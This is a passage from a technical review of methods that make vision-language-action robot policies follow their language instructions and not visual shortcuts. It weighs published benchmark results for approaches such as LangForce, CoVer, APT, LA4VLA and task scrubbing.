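With the full method, π0's average success on five sets of tasks from VLABench, a simulated benchmark, rose from 47% to 64%, and π0.5's rose from 41% to 67%. The contrastive loss contributed little to the gain. Without it, π0 still reached 61%, and with 250 episodes per version, a three-point difference could easily be chance. Removing another loss, which directs attention from the instruction's words to the target patches, lowered success to 52%. On a real robot, π0 picked out the specified bottle in 5 of 20 trials without the full method and 15 of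 20 with it. The full method therefore probably improves object selection, mainly through components other than the contrastive loss.

### Verifiers that leave the policy unchanged

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, trained a one-billion-parameter verifier called CoVer with InfoNCE. It matches an image and instruction with a sequence of recent and upcoming actions, and the negatives are the other action sequences in a batch of 32,768. At run time it works with an ordinary policy:

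1. A vision-language model writes eight versions of the user's instruction.
2. The policy proposes five action chunks for each version.
3. CoVer scores all 40 chunks against the original instruction.
4. The system picks the version with the highest average score and executes its best chunk.

Here the image and the instruction are on the same side of the comparison, which changes the shortcut. The information they jointly share with the actions is I(v;a) + I(a;ℓ|v), and the first term, which a model can learn by matching actions with images, is the easy part. If the image shows the arm above a sink with the gripper closed, most action sequences from other episodes will not fit, whatever the instruction. Kwok and colleagues found that CoVer retrieved the right actions more often with more data and larger batches, but this alone does not show that it uses the instruction.

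Large batches also bring more false negatives. If the 60,000 trajectories in BridgeData V2, which CoVer was trained on, were equally long, each example would share its batch with an average of about 0.5 other examples from the same trajectory. The actions in those examples fit the instruction but come from a different moment, so the loss partly rewards matching actions to the right moment.

The robot results are better evidence. On difficult rewordings of four familiar SimplerEnv tasks, π0 succeeded 41.5% of the time, and CoVer raised this by 16 percentage points. On three tasks with other objects in view, π0 succeeded 29.7% of the time, and CoVer added 31 points. Using one random rewording without the verifier barely changed the success rates (42.3% and 28.7%), so the gain depended on choosing well among the candidates. With CoVer, a version of π0 trained on rewordings reached 65.5% and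 62.0%. CoVer's larger gain on the tasks with other objects in view fits the idea that it helps the robot pick the right object.

These tests changed the wording but kept the task, so they do not show that CoVer would reject the usual action when the user asks for something else. A verifier may also help by choosing better movements, regardless of the instruction. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier for each task on π0.5's own successes and failures. The verifiers never receive the instruction, but using them to choose between two candidates still raised average success on four LIBERO tasks from 78.8% to 82.3%, while a random choice gave 77.5%. On three real-robot tasks, success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%.

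A verifier can also only choose among the candidates the policy proposes, and real candidates are much more alike than independent samples would be. A policy that ignores the instruction will send all 40 candidates to the same object, and if that object is the wrong one, the verifier has no correct candidate to choose. If each candidate instead had an independent 5% chance of heading for the instructed object, at least one of the 40 would do so 87% of the time.

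Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) instead use a similar model for training in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*. In their robot, a vision-language model turns a broad goal, such as lining up some blocks, into a short instruction, and SmolVLA carries it out. They trained a ranking model with InfoNCE to match images and actions with short instructions, using the other instructions in each batch of 64 as negatives. All the scenes show coloured blocks on a table, so many of these wrong instructions were probably feasible, which would make the actions more useful for finding the right instruction than they would be in a mixture of kitchens and desks.

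The ranking model then scored several pairs of instructions and actions for each situation. Wulff and colleagues used the best and worst pairs as a preference pair to update the vision-language model, and left SmolVLA unchanged. The average action error went from 0.164 to 0.163. It was also 0.163 when they ranked the pairs with SigLIP 2, an existing model that compares images with text and takes no actions as input, so including actions in the ranking brought no measurable benefit.

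However, the experiment could hardly have detected such an effect. The preference training lasted only 100 steps at a very low learning rate. Even with the correct short instructions, the directions of SmolVLA's predicted movements had almost no correlation with the recorded ones, so better instructions were unlikely to improve the actions.

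## Does making a policy predict its own instruction help?

A verifier judges an action from outside the policy. Some researchers build a similar check into the policy's training by having part of the network predict the instruction from the features that the policy uses to choose its action. If the prediction is correct, those features must encode the instruction.

How much this guarantees depends on the image. Let z be the action features and L the average loss, in bits, when a predictor guesses the instruction ℓ from z and the image v together. No predictor can have a lower average loss than the uncertainty H(ℓ|v,z), so

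I(z;ℓ|v) ≥ H(ℓ|v) − L.

If a scene has four equally likely tasks, H(ℓ|v) is 2 bits, and perfect prediction shows that the features carry both bits. With only one task, the predictor can be perfect just by recognising the scene, so the bound is zero.

Even a high value is about the features and not the actions. When the action expert works from z, whatever its actions reveal about the instruction has to pass through z, which gives

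I(a;ℓ|v) ≤ I(z;ℓ|v).

The loss can therefore make the instruction available to the action expert, but it cannot make the action expert use it.

### Earlier work in navigation and planning

The idea is older than VLAs. In 2018, Daniel Fried and colleagues trained a "speaker" model that writes directions for a given route. They used it to create extra training examples and choose among candidate routes by how well each one explained the user's directions. In 2020, Fengda Zhu and colleagues gave a navigation policy several auxiliary reasoning tasks, including retelling the instruction from the path travelled so far. Both methods predict the words from a particular route, so a different route can make different words more likely.

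Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023), in *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation through Instruction Prediction*, used prediction to teach planning. Their agents receive a goal, and the demonstrations also come with a text for each step, such as "open the door". The agent never gets the step text as input. Instead, a decoder g has to predict it from the agent's features z, and the training loss is

L = −Σ log π(a|z) − λ Σ log g(x|z),

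where x is the step text and λ sets its weight. The decoder is unnecessary once training ends.

On the hardest level of BabyAI, a simulated grid world, making the policy predict its instructions raised success from 40.2% to 70.3% with 50,000 demonstrations. Predicting future actions instead gave 37.0%, so adding just any extra task was not enough. When only half of the demonstrations had step-by-step instructions, success was still 68.6%. With 12,500 demonstrations, however, the gain was only about two percentage points.

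The method barely changed the success rate on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks, raising it from 28.3% to 28.5%. Hejna and colleagues found that a model could predict 96.9% of the words and word pieces in ALFRED's step-by-step instructions from the goal alone, compared with 86.4% in BabyAI. They concluded that predicting a text helps little when the model can already infer it from its inputs. The method may therefore help little in robot manipulation, where the image usually reveals the instruction.

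### How LangForce works

LangForce applies instruction prediction to a VLA, and here the text to predict is the same instruction that the policy receives. Lian and colleagues start from an identity:

log [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v).

The left side measures how much more likely the action becomes given the instruction, and the right side measures how much more likely the instruction becomes given the action. Averaged over the data, both equal I(a;ℓ|v). An action unrelated to the instruction contributes zero, so maximising the right side should penalise a policy that follows the image alone.

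To put this into practice, they modify the Qwen3-VL policy from their vision-only pilots:

1. They add 64 learned tokens, the latent action queries, to the vision-language model's input. The action expert receives only the features of these tokens, not those of the whole image and sentence.
2. They run the model on two orderings of the input. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In the prior branch, the order is image, queries, instruction, so the queries see only the image. In the posterior branch, the order is image, instruction, queries, so the queries see both.
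3. The action expert learns to produce the recorded action from the query features of either branch.
4. The vision-language model also predicts the words of the instruction in the prior branch, where they follow the image and the queries.

Let H be the query features in the prior branch. The log-likelihood ratio is

R = log p(ℓ|v,H) − sg[log p(ℓ|v)],

where sg, for "stop gradient", tells training to treat the second term as a constant. Without it, the model could raise R simply by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image. The complete loss is

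L = (1 − λ) L_post + λ L_prior − β R,

with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. L_post and L_prior are the flow-matching losses of the two branches. Only the posterior branch runs on the robot, so the extra training adds no cost there.

### The reported gains

Lian and colleagues compared LangForce with the ordinary version of the same policy.

| Test | Ordinary policy | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
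| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Real robot, four vegetables | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, one block in a trained colour | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Real robot, one block in a new colour | 6.7% | 30.0% |

*LangForce* reports inconsistent SimplerEnv results. Its tables give the method a score of 66.5%, but its discussion of the ablations gives 63.5%. It reports the gain over the baseline as both 11.3 and 8.8 points, and the gain on one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, as both 25.0 and 15.0 points. The smaller gains match an older baseline score for the eggplant task, which was 64.2% in the first version of the paper, then titled *BayesianVLA*, and 54.2% in the later one. With the older score, the baseline would average 57.7%, though the first version also gives that average as 55.2%.

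A bigger problem is that the baseline scores higher elsewhere. *StarVLA* (2026), which describes the code base on which Lian and colleagues built LangForce, reports an average of 65.3% over five evaluations for the same ordinary design, with the same vision-language model and the same two training datasets. LangForce scores only 1.2 points higher than that. StarVLA's *Model Zoo*, a list of the project's released models, even includes an ordinary policy that scores 71.4% with a smaller vision-language model and BridgeData V2 as its only robot data.

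The 65.3% may be somewhat inflated, because the number of training steps differs between models, which suggests that the developers picked good checkpoints. Results on this benchmark also vary a lot. For another of its designs, StarVLA gives 64.6% in the report and 42.7% in the list of models, apparently with the same data, so an 11-point difference between two training runs is weak evidence.

The same caution applies to the ablations, which split the SimplerEnv gain into parts.

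| Version | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| With a loss for predicting the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| With the 64 queries only | 57.5% |
| Queries and both branches, without the likelihood ratio (β = 0) | 61.3% |
| Likelihood ratio, without the prior branch's action loss (λ = 0) | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce (β = 0.1) | 66.5% |
| Full LangForce with a larger weight (β = 0.3) | 61.6% |

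Taken at face value, the likelihood ratio contributes 5.2 of the 11.3 points, and the queries and the second branch contribute the other 6.1. Tripling the ratio's weight removes nearly all of its contribution.

On RoboCasa, where the vision-only model averaged 44.7%, LangForce's gains were uneven.

| Tasks | Vision only | Ordinary policy | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object away and close the door or drawer (6) | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
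| Move an object from a cutting board (5) | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Move an object from a placemat (4) | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| Move an object from a tray (5) | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| Move an object from a plate (4) | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

Nearly two-thirds of the total gain comes from the closing and tray tasks. The model with no instruction also beat the ordinary policy on those tasks, and LangForce beat that model by only about two points, so the improvement there may not depend on the instruction. The placemat tasks are better evidence that LangForce uses the instruction, since it beat both other models by at least ten points.

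The vegetable test is the strongest result. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, so the scene alone did not determine the task. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71. That difference is too large to be chance variation between trials, though each method seems to have been trained only once. The counts do not distinguish picking the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one, so LangForce's higher success on all four vegetables could come from more reliable grasping.

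### What the likelihood ratio can teach

The identity behind LangForce is about the action a. The loss replaces the action with H, the query features in the prior branch, and those features depend only on the image. Once the image is known, they cannot add any information about the instruction:

I(H;ℓ|v) = 0.

In a scene with four equally likely tasks, a predictor given only the image assigns the correct instruction a probability of 1/4 on average. If it is also given the recorded action, it can identify the task and raise that probability to 1, a gain of 2 bits. The query features are the same for all four tasks because the image is the same, so adding them instead of the action leaves the average at 1/4 and the gain at zero.

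Lian and colleagues argue that the queries represent an action. In the prior branch, the action expert has to produce the recorded movement from them, so predicting the instruction from them should approximate p(ℓ|v,a), where a is the action this branch would produce. But the branch predicts that action from the image alone, so the action can reflect what the robot usually does in the scene but not what the user asked for this time.

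The subtraction doesn't change what the model learns, either. Training treats log p(ℓ|v) as a constant, so the gradient of R equals the gradient of log p(ℓ|v,H), which is an ordinary loss for predicting the instruction from the image, routed partly through the queries. Lian and colleagues tested a plain version of that loss as a control (the 56.9% above) and warned that it "can sharpen the vision shortcut". The same warning seems to apply to the likelihood ratio.

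Yu and Ye implement the method for StarVLA in *LangForce.py*. StarVLA integrated LangForce in February 2026, according to Lian and colleagues. The code has the same structure, in which the gradient passes only through the text predicted after the image and the queries. It also adds a gate, absent from the paper, that gives the likelihood ratio more weight when the image already predicts the instruction well, which is when the action has least to add. By default, the code also stops the prior branch's action loss from changing the vision-language model, so only the text loss directly shapes the query features in that branch. The file is marked as version 5 and may differ from the code behind the published results.

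Two observations support Lian and colleagues. After training with the plain prediction loss, the model tended to answer general questions with robot commands. When asked what an LLM is, it replied with an instruction to pick up some broccoli, while the LangForce model gave a normal explanation. LangForce also became worse than the ordinary policy at predicting instructions from LIBERO-Goal images, with an average loss of 9.47 nats per token against 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Lian and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps a healthy uncertainty about the task.

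The losses are too high to measure that uncertainty, though. Ten equally likely instructions have an entropy of 2.3 nats for the whole sentence, so a model that had learned the ten sentences would have a loss well under one nat per token. Both models are bad at producing the text in this setting. One possible explanation for both observations is that LangForce is trained to write instructions only after the 64 queries. It may have learned to write them when the queries are present, while its other language behaviour stayed mostly the same.

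The likelihood ratio does not directly make actions depend more on instructions. It never applies to the posterior branch, which controls the robot, and can affect that branch only through shared weights. It could still help because predicting the word "eggplant" from a picture requires the model to keep the link between the word and the vegetable, which ordinary robot training may weaken. The posterior branch could then use that link when the user names an eggplant. This benefit would come from preserving the vision-language model's knowledge, not from penalising the shortcut.

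### LangForce with changed instructions

*APT* (Xu et al.) tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO. When the instruction named another object in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 48% of trials on Spatial, 10% on Object, 11% on Goal and 15% on Long. π0.5 scored 0% or 1% on each suite. The instruction clearly had some effect on what LangForce did.

When the objects swapped places instead, LangForce scored lower than π0.5, with 11% against 20% on Spatial, 10% against 17% on Object and 4% against 38% on Goal. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it underuses the visual cues it needs to adapt to a new layout. The scores would also fit a policy that uses the instruction to retrieve a memorised movement.

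The comparison cannot show that the likelihood ratio caused either result, because LangForce and π0.5 use different vision-language models and pretraining. The test also did not include the ordinary version of LangForce's policy. Xu and colleagues' method also starts from Qwen3-VL but has no loss for predicting the instruction. With changed instructions, one version of it got the same scores as LangForce on Spatial, Object and Goal, and it got 3% on Long. Evidently, something other than instruction prediction can produce most of this improvement.

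### Predicting something more specific than the instruction

An auxiliary loss can also train a policy to capture information that the action needs more directly, such as where the object is. *GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues) adds three sets of attention heads to π0's action expert. An attention head controls which parts of the input the model uses.

- The object heads learn to look at the object to grasp or its destination. If m is the share of their attention that falls on a mask of the right region, the loss is −log m.
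- The skill heads learn to identify the current stage of the task, such as picking or placing, from labels for the coming moments.
- The depth heads have no loss of their own. They can draw only on features from a separate network that estimates depth.

The new heads join the original network through a connection that starts at zero, so π0 behaves as before when training begins. Vision-language and segmentation models produce most of the labels, and 92% of episodes needed no human correction.

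On LIBERO-Plus, average success rose from 68.2% to 75.4%. It rose from 62.3% to 73.7% with a different camera angle and from 69.6% to 79.9% with a different layout, but barely changed with reworded instructions (63.1% to 62.6%). On two real robots, success with distracting objects on the table rose from 44.2% to 67.5%, though it rose almost as much in familiar conditions, from 55.8% to 75.8%.

As Jia and colleagues intended, the object heads learned to attend to the object, whose share of attention rose from 8.1% to 84.0%. But the masks mark the object that the demonstrator used. If a scene always comes with the same task, a head can find that object and reach the same low loss without reading the instruction. A policy can become much better at looking at the alphabet soup and still reach for it when someone asks for tomato sauce. Jia and colleagues' tests include rewordings and distractors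 but no instruction that asks for a different object in a familiar scene, so their gains are evidence of better perception and motor skill.

In *Language-Forcing*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared several texts as training targets for a humanoid world action model. An extra loss pulls the model's features for the predicted video towards an encoding of the text. The best text was a vision-language model's description of how far the task had progressed and what would happen next, which raised average success on seven simulated tasks from 68.4% to 79.2%. A caption of the future image worked less well, and the task instruction was the worst of the three.

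They also shuffled the progress descriptions among demonstrations of the same task, so each text still matched the task but not the moment it was paired with. Success was 15.95 points lower, at about 63%, worse than with no text. A text that only identifies the task seems to teach such a policy very little. Since the tasks include football, boxing and sitting on a sofa, which are easy to tell apart in an image, the gain from better descriptions probably comes from better control of the body rather than closer attention to the user's words.

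### Detecting a prediction that leaves the actions alone

A policy that receives the instruction can achieve a low prediction loss by copying that instruction. Suppose half of the features in z describe the scene and the other half store the instruction. The text decoder can reproduce the stored instruction without error, while the action expert uses only the scene features and performs the usual task for that scene. If the demonstrations contain one task per scene, both losses are at their minimum even though the robot ignores the instruction. LangForce prevents this copying by hiding the instruction from the queries in the prior branch, but the image is then the only source for the prediction.

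Changing only the instruction and watching the robot can reveal whether a policy ignores its instruction, which measuring how well the policy predicts that instruction cannot. For LangForce, this test should include a version that keeps both branches and differs only in having β = 0.

A shuffling control could also show what the likelihood ratio contributes. On LIBERO-Goal, where the opening frames look alike for all ten tasks, one could swap the instructions between tasks for those frames in the likelihood ratio only, keeping the policy's own input and the recorded actions correct. If the ratio ties instructions to actions, the swap should remove its benefit or hurt performance. If it only teaches the model which instructions are likely in a scene, the swap should make almost no difference, because the same ten instructions still appear equally often with the same image.

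## Can training stop vision from choosing the task?

A policy trained to predict its instruction can still select its task based on the camera image rather than the instruction. To reduce this reliance on the image, some methods train the policy on images and words at different stages, and others alter the visual features so that the task is harder to identify from them.

### Learning from images first

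In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split a policy into two factors:

π(a|v,ℓ) ∝ p(a|v) L(ℓ|v,a).

The prior, p(a|v), is a vision-only policy that captures what a robot might sensibly do in a scene. The likelihood, L(ℓ|v,a), measures how well each of those actions fits the instruction. Their method, BayesVLA, learns them in turn:

1. Train the prior on half of the demonstrations, without instructions.
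2. Freeze the prior and add new attention layers. These receive the words, along with image features weighted by how well each patch of the image matches the words.
3. Train the new layers and the final action layer on the other half of the demonstrations.

This procedure covers what the robot does after it touches an object. To choose a grasp, BayesVLA uses AnyGrasp, an existing model that proposes feasible grasps for the objects in view, and trains a small network to pick the proposal that fits the instruction.

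Xu and colleagues argue that the frozen prior has already learned what can be learned from the image, so the policy can lower its loss further only by using the instruction. This works only for scenes that appear with several tasks in the training data. If a scene appears with only one task, the prior already predicts the right behaviour, and freezing it preserves the vision shortcut.

On LIBERO-Object, where a policy can infer the task from the scene alone, BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of trials when the instruction named a different object, compared with 1% for π0.5. Pretraining the language part on more varied instructions did not raise the 10% success rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the limited language in LIBERO's training data.

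On its own pick-and-place benchmark, which puts four of 25 objects in a random layout, BayesVLA did much better than its π0.5 baseline. It succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects, 56% with new objects and 60% with new containers, compared with 48%, 38% and 40% for π0.5. But that baseline was probably poorly trained, because a later paper from the same group, *APT*, reports π0.5 scores of 84%, 70% and 86% on these tests, which match or exceed BayesVLA's.

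Xu and colleagues made a more informative comparison within BayesVLA, replacing the staged training of the after-contact part with ordinary single-stage training plus guidance. Success with new containers fell from 60% to 48%, while the other three scores fell by at most four points. This makes sense because the after-contact part determines where to put the object, and only the container test has an unfamiliar destination.

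### Giving the action expert a head start

Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to more conventional VLAs in *APT*, short for action expert pretraining. They argue that an action expert with random initial weights quickly settles on visual shortcuts, and that its noisy gradients then damage the vision-language model's grasp of language. π0.5 limits this damage with knowledge insulation, which blocks gradients from the action expert to the vision-language model. APT instead prepares the action expert in advance:

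1. Freeze the vision-language model, hide the words and train a half-depth action expert to predict actions from visual features.
2. Insert a new layer after each existing one, reveal the words and train all the layers of the action expert. Unlike in BayesVLA, the prior keeps learning.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the target tasks.

Learned gates control how strongly the vision-language model's features enter each layer of the action expert. This adds language information without abruptly overwriting what the expert learned from images.

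Xu and colleagues try to counter the vision shortcut by first training a vision-only policy. They argue that the policy has no instruction to ignore at this stage, and that it learns the movements it will later need to connect with words. To test the effect, they trained their model with and without this stage on the same pick-and-place benchmark.

| Vision-language model | Training stages | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
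|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated from the action expert | One | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Insulated from the action expert | Two | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Trained with the action expert | One | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Trained with the action expert | Two | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

The extra vision-only stage improved results in every column by 6 to 50 points, whether or not the vision-language model was insulated. Since each scene contains several objects, the instruction matters in these tests. But the extra stage should also improve how well the robot handles objects, which may account for part of the gain.

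LIBERO-PRO is harder. When the instruction named a different object, the version of APT that also trains the vision-language model succeeded in 62% of trials on Spatial, 20% on Goal, 17% on Object and 12% on Long, while π0.5 scored near zero. When objects swapped places, APT scored 62% on Spatial but only 10% on Goal, well below π0.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor Goal result to collisions with obstacles and say that the robot usually went for the right target.

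After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations, APT and π0.5 did about equally well on a real robot with familiar objects (29 and 27 successes in 30 trials each). With new objects, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials and π0.5 in 36. The two also performed similarly when a person gave two familiar tasks one at a time. When one prompt contained both tasks, APT usually completed both, while π0.5 nearly always failed, often by trying to put every object in the storage box that only the first task required. These results are good evidence that APT makes better use of language, but APT also uses a newer vision-language model than π0.5, so the staged training may explain only part of the difference.

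### Learning from words first

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, do the reverse and withhold the images. To show why this might help, they first trained a small VLA on short movements such as "move upward to approach the target", then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. With the usual image, the predicted movement went in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 66% with a different image from the same scene. It fell to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the image was pulling the predictions away from the instructed direction.

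Their remedy has three steps:

1. Divide existing demonstrations into short movements. Pauses and gripper changes suggest where to cut, and a vision-language model writes a description of each movement that avoids colours, materials and other details of appearance. People then discard bad segments. This turned 9,560 recordings from DROID, a large real-robot dataset, into 33,116 short episodes.
2. Train the policy to predict each movement from the description and the robot's joint and gripper state, with the images masked.
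3. Fine-tune it on the target tasks with images.

In the last step, the policy still has to learn where things are, but by then it already connects words such as "lower" and "left" with movements.

For a fair comparison, Lin and colleagues pretrained another policy on the same short episodes with the images restored. They fine-tuned every version on the same 300 demonstrations of three tasks. In each task, the starting scene is the same for every target, so only the instruction identifies the right button, shelf position or grid cell.

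| Pretraining | Press one of four buttons | Put a book in one of three places | Put a drink in one of nine cells | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% | 40% | 38.3% |
| With images | 50% | 40% | 55% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 85% | 65% | 95% | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 75% | 85% | 90% | 83.3% |

Removing the images raised the success rate by 33 points, or 20 more successes in 60 trials. That is much stronger evidence than the corresponding gain on LIBERO, from 94.4% to 95.3%. It also suggests that the benefit comes from more than showing the action expert data in advance. However, two of the tasks specify a position, which particularly suits a policy trained on directions. All the targets were also familiar, so the policy could have memorised a movement for each one.

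Lin and colleagues also repeated their direction test on the pretrained policy. The policy moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases, and in 95% when the robot's state came from an opposite movement. But they masked the images and ran the test before fine-tuning, so it does not show that the finished policy would follow the instruction when the image is misleading, which was the original problem.

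A larger model, *Qwen-VLA* (2026), uses the same idea. Its action decoder learns from text alone before three further stages that include ordinary training with images. APT and LA4VLA hide opposite inputs, and both report large gains. Comparing them directly on the same model and data would help show which order works better.

### Subtracting the visual bias

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, try to identify the visual bias inside the network and remove it. They run π0.5 with and without the instruction, and compare how its attention features vary in the two cases. Let Σ₁ be the covariance of the features with the instruction and Σ₀ the covariance without it. Directions in which Σ₀ − Σ₁ is positive are those where the features vary more without the words, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as visual bias. If the columns of U are the strongest of these directions, the corrected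 features are

F′ = F − β(FU)Uᵀ.

With the chosen setting of β = 0.15, this removes 15% of each feature's component along those directions. The method relies on the strong assumption that these directions encode the shortcut. They may also encode object positions, which the robot needs, and performance did fall when β rose to 0.2.

A second correction applies to the actions. If u₁ is the predicted flow-matching velocity with the instruction and u₀ is the velocity without it, CofactVLA amplifies the part of u₁ perpendicular to u₀. The part along u₀ keeps its original size, so the correction does not remove the visual bias, although the paper says it does. The method also does not amplify the necessary change when that change lies along u₀, as when the robot would go right without the instruction but the user wants it to go left.

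On a real robot, CofactVLA raised π0.5's average success rate from 71.0% to 90.8% in familiar conditions and from 23.5% to 75.8% in altered ones. The alterations were mostly extra objects, different plates and new tablecloths, with one reworded instruction. None was a request for a different goal in a familiar scene. CofactVLA clearly makes π0.5 less sensitive to its surroundings, but these tests don't show whether it makes the robot more responsive to its instructions.

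### Task scrubbing

In October 2026, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues introduced task scrubbing in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They studied the case where an irrelevant cue z, such as the camera angle, always accompanies the same task. A policy that uses the instruction, π(a|u,ℓ), and one that uses the cue instead, π(a|u,z), then fit the demonstrations equally well, where u is the visual information the robot needs. Task scrubbing changes the training loss to make the policy that uses the cue harder to learn.

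They add a small classifier that exists only during training:

1. Average the visual tokens, which are the features of the image patches from all cameras, before they enter the language model or action network.
2. Have the classifier predict the task from this average. Its error is the cross-entropy loss L_task.
3. Train the whole system on L = L_action + w L_task, where w sets the strength of the extra loss.
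4. Reverse the sign of the classifier's gradient where it passes back into the visual pathway.

The classifier therefore learns to reduce L_task. The reversal trains the visual pathway to reduce L_action − w L_task, which favors features that help the robot act but make the task hard to predict. This technique, called domain-adversarial training, is well established in computer vision.

The training needs a visual pathway that can change. SmolVLA normally freezes its visual encoder, so Gerigk and colleagues add a small trainable adapter to it. The adapter's output starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did without the adapter.

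### When the cue and the instruction disagree

The main test uses two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, a design borrowed from Xing and colleagues. At test time, Gerigk and colleagues swap the angles, so that the camera angle matches one task and the instruction describes the other. They count a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closes nearer the wrong bowl. In a similar RoboTwin test, the robot puts a cube on the left or right mat, and the background colour is the misleading cue.

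The table gives averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing. "Crossed" means the cue and the instruction disagree, and "matched" means they agree, as they did in training.

| Test and model | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Success, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| LIBERO: π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| LIBERO: SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
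| LIBERO: SmolVLA with an older backbone | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| RoboTwin: π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| RoboTwin: π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| RoboTwin: SmolVLA | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 98% → 95% |
| RoboTwin: SmolVLA with an older backbone | 0% → 83% | 100% → 0% | 90% → 89% |

π0 gives the clearest result. It went for the wrong bowl in almost every crossed trial before scrubbing and in none afterwards, with practically no loss on the matched trials. Better motor skill could not explain such a change in which bowl the gripper approaches. About half the crossed trials still failed, but for other reasons.

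The method is less reliable for π0.5. Two of its three LIBERO runs lost the shortcut, and the third kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. Its success on matched trials also dropped by 21 points on LIBERO and 40 on RoboTwin.

SmolVLA never took the shortcut in either test, so its improvement needs a different explanation. Before scrubbing, it usually failed without going for the object or side that the cue suggested. An unfamiliar pairing of view and instruction may have disrupted its movements, and scrubbing seems to have made it more tolerant of the new pairing.

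Scrubbing also improved instruction following on a real two-armed robot, which had to put a cup on the left or right target. In training, purple cups always went left, with a blue towel in the background, and green cups always went right, without the towel. When these cues conflicted with the instruction, SmolVLA with the older backbone followed the cues in all 40 trials. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction and succeeded in all 40. Ordinary SmolVLA improved from 47.5% to 92.5%. With cup colour as the only cue, the gains were smaller, from 57.5% to 87.5% for the older backbone and from 77.5% to 95.0% for ordinary SmolVLA. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the real-robot tests did not include π0 or π0.5.

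### Measuring what steers the action

Action margin, one of the two internal measures that Gerigk and colleagues propose, compares the model's state in a crossed case with its usual states for the two tasks. Let h(x) be the average of the action tokens' final-layer features for a crossed input x. Let c_task be the average state for the instructed task with its usual cue, and c_cue the average state for the other task, whose cue is now in view. Then

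m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin is −1 if the state matches the instructed task exactly, +1 if it matches the task suggested by the cue, and 0 if it is equally far from both. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, higher margins went with higher shortcut rates (rank correlation 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Language share measures how much of the difference between the two tasks comes from the words. Let A and B be the tasks, c_A and c_B their average states with the usual cues, and u the unit vector pointing from c_B to c_A. Two quantities measure movement along this line:

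- S_L is the average change when the instruction switches from B to A and the image stays the same.
- S_V is the average change when the visual cue switches from B to A and the instruction stays the same.

The language share is

|S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|).

If both cues have equally many images, S_L + S_V equals the distance between c_A and c_B. For example, if that distance is 10 units, with 2 from changing the words and 8 from changing the view, the language share is 0.2. The language share rose sharply with scrubbing, but in ordinary training it did not rise enough to prevent the shortcut and sometimes fell.

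### Why the same data produce different policies

The models in these tests differ greatly in how easily they learn the shortcut from the same demonstrations. To find out why, Gerigk and colleagues kept SmolVLA's design but swapped its backbone, the vision-language model inside it. Of the backbones they tried, PaliGemma, which π0 uses, made SmolVLA most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL scored best on general vision-language benchmarks, but the policy built on it also had a high shortcut rate and succeeded less often.

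They then blocked the action tokens' attention to one kind of input at a time, layer by layer, and measured the change in action margin. In all three models they examined, visual information pushed the action towards the misleading cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the words largely reversed this push in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut more readily, the words reversed it only weakly or pushed the action further towards the cue.

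This locates the difference, but it is still unclear what in a backbone's pretraining produces the correction. Pretraining on robot actions also matters. On RoboTwin, a version of SmolVLA with the same backbone but a randomly initialised action expert took the shortcut in every crossed trial, while the ordinary version never did. But action pretraining is not enough by itself, because π0 and π0.5 also have it and took the shortcut almost every time.

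### The cue is still there

Scrubbing does not erase the task from the visual features. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but when Gerigk and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the finished features, those classifiers could still consistently identify the task.

The below-chance accuracy helps explain this. If two tasks are equally common and a classifier is wrong more than half the time, reversing its answers would beat guessing, so the features must still contain information. The classifier fails because the features have changed since its last update. These changes also make the visual cue harder for the action expert to use, while the instruction remains a stable guide to the task. Scrubbing works by making the cue harder to use during training. Later fine-tuning without scrubbing might bring the shortcut back, which would be worth testing.

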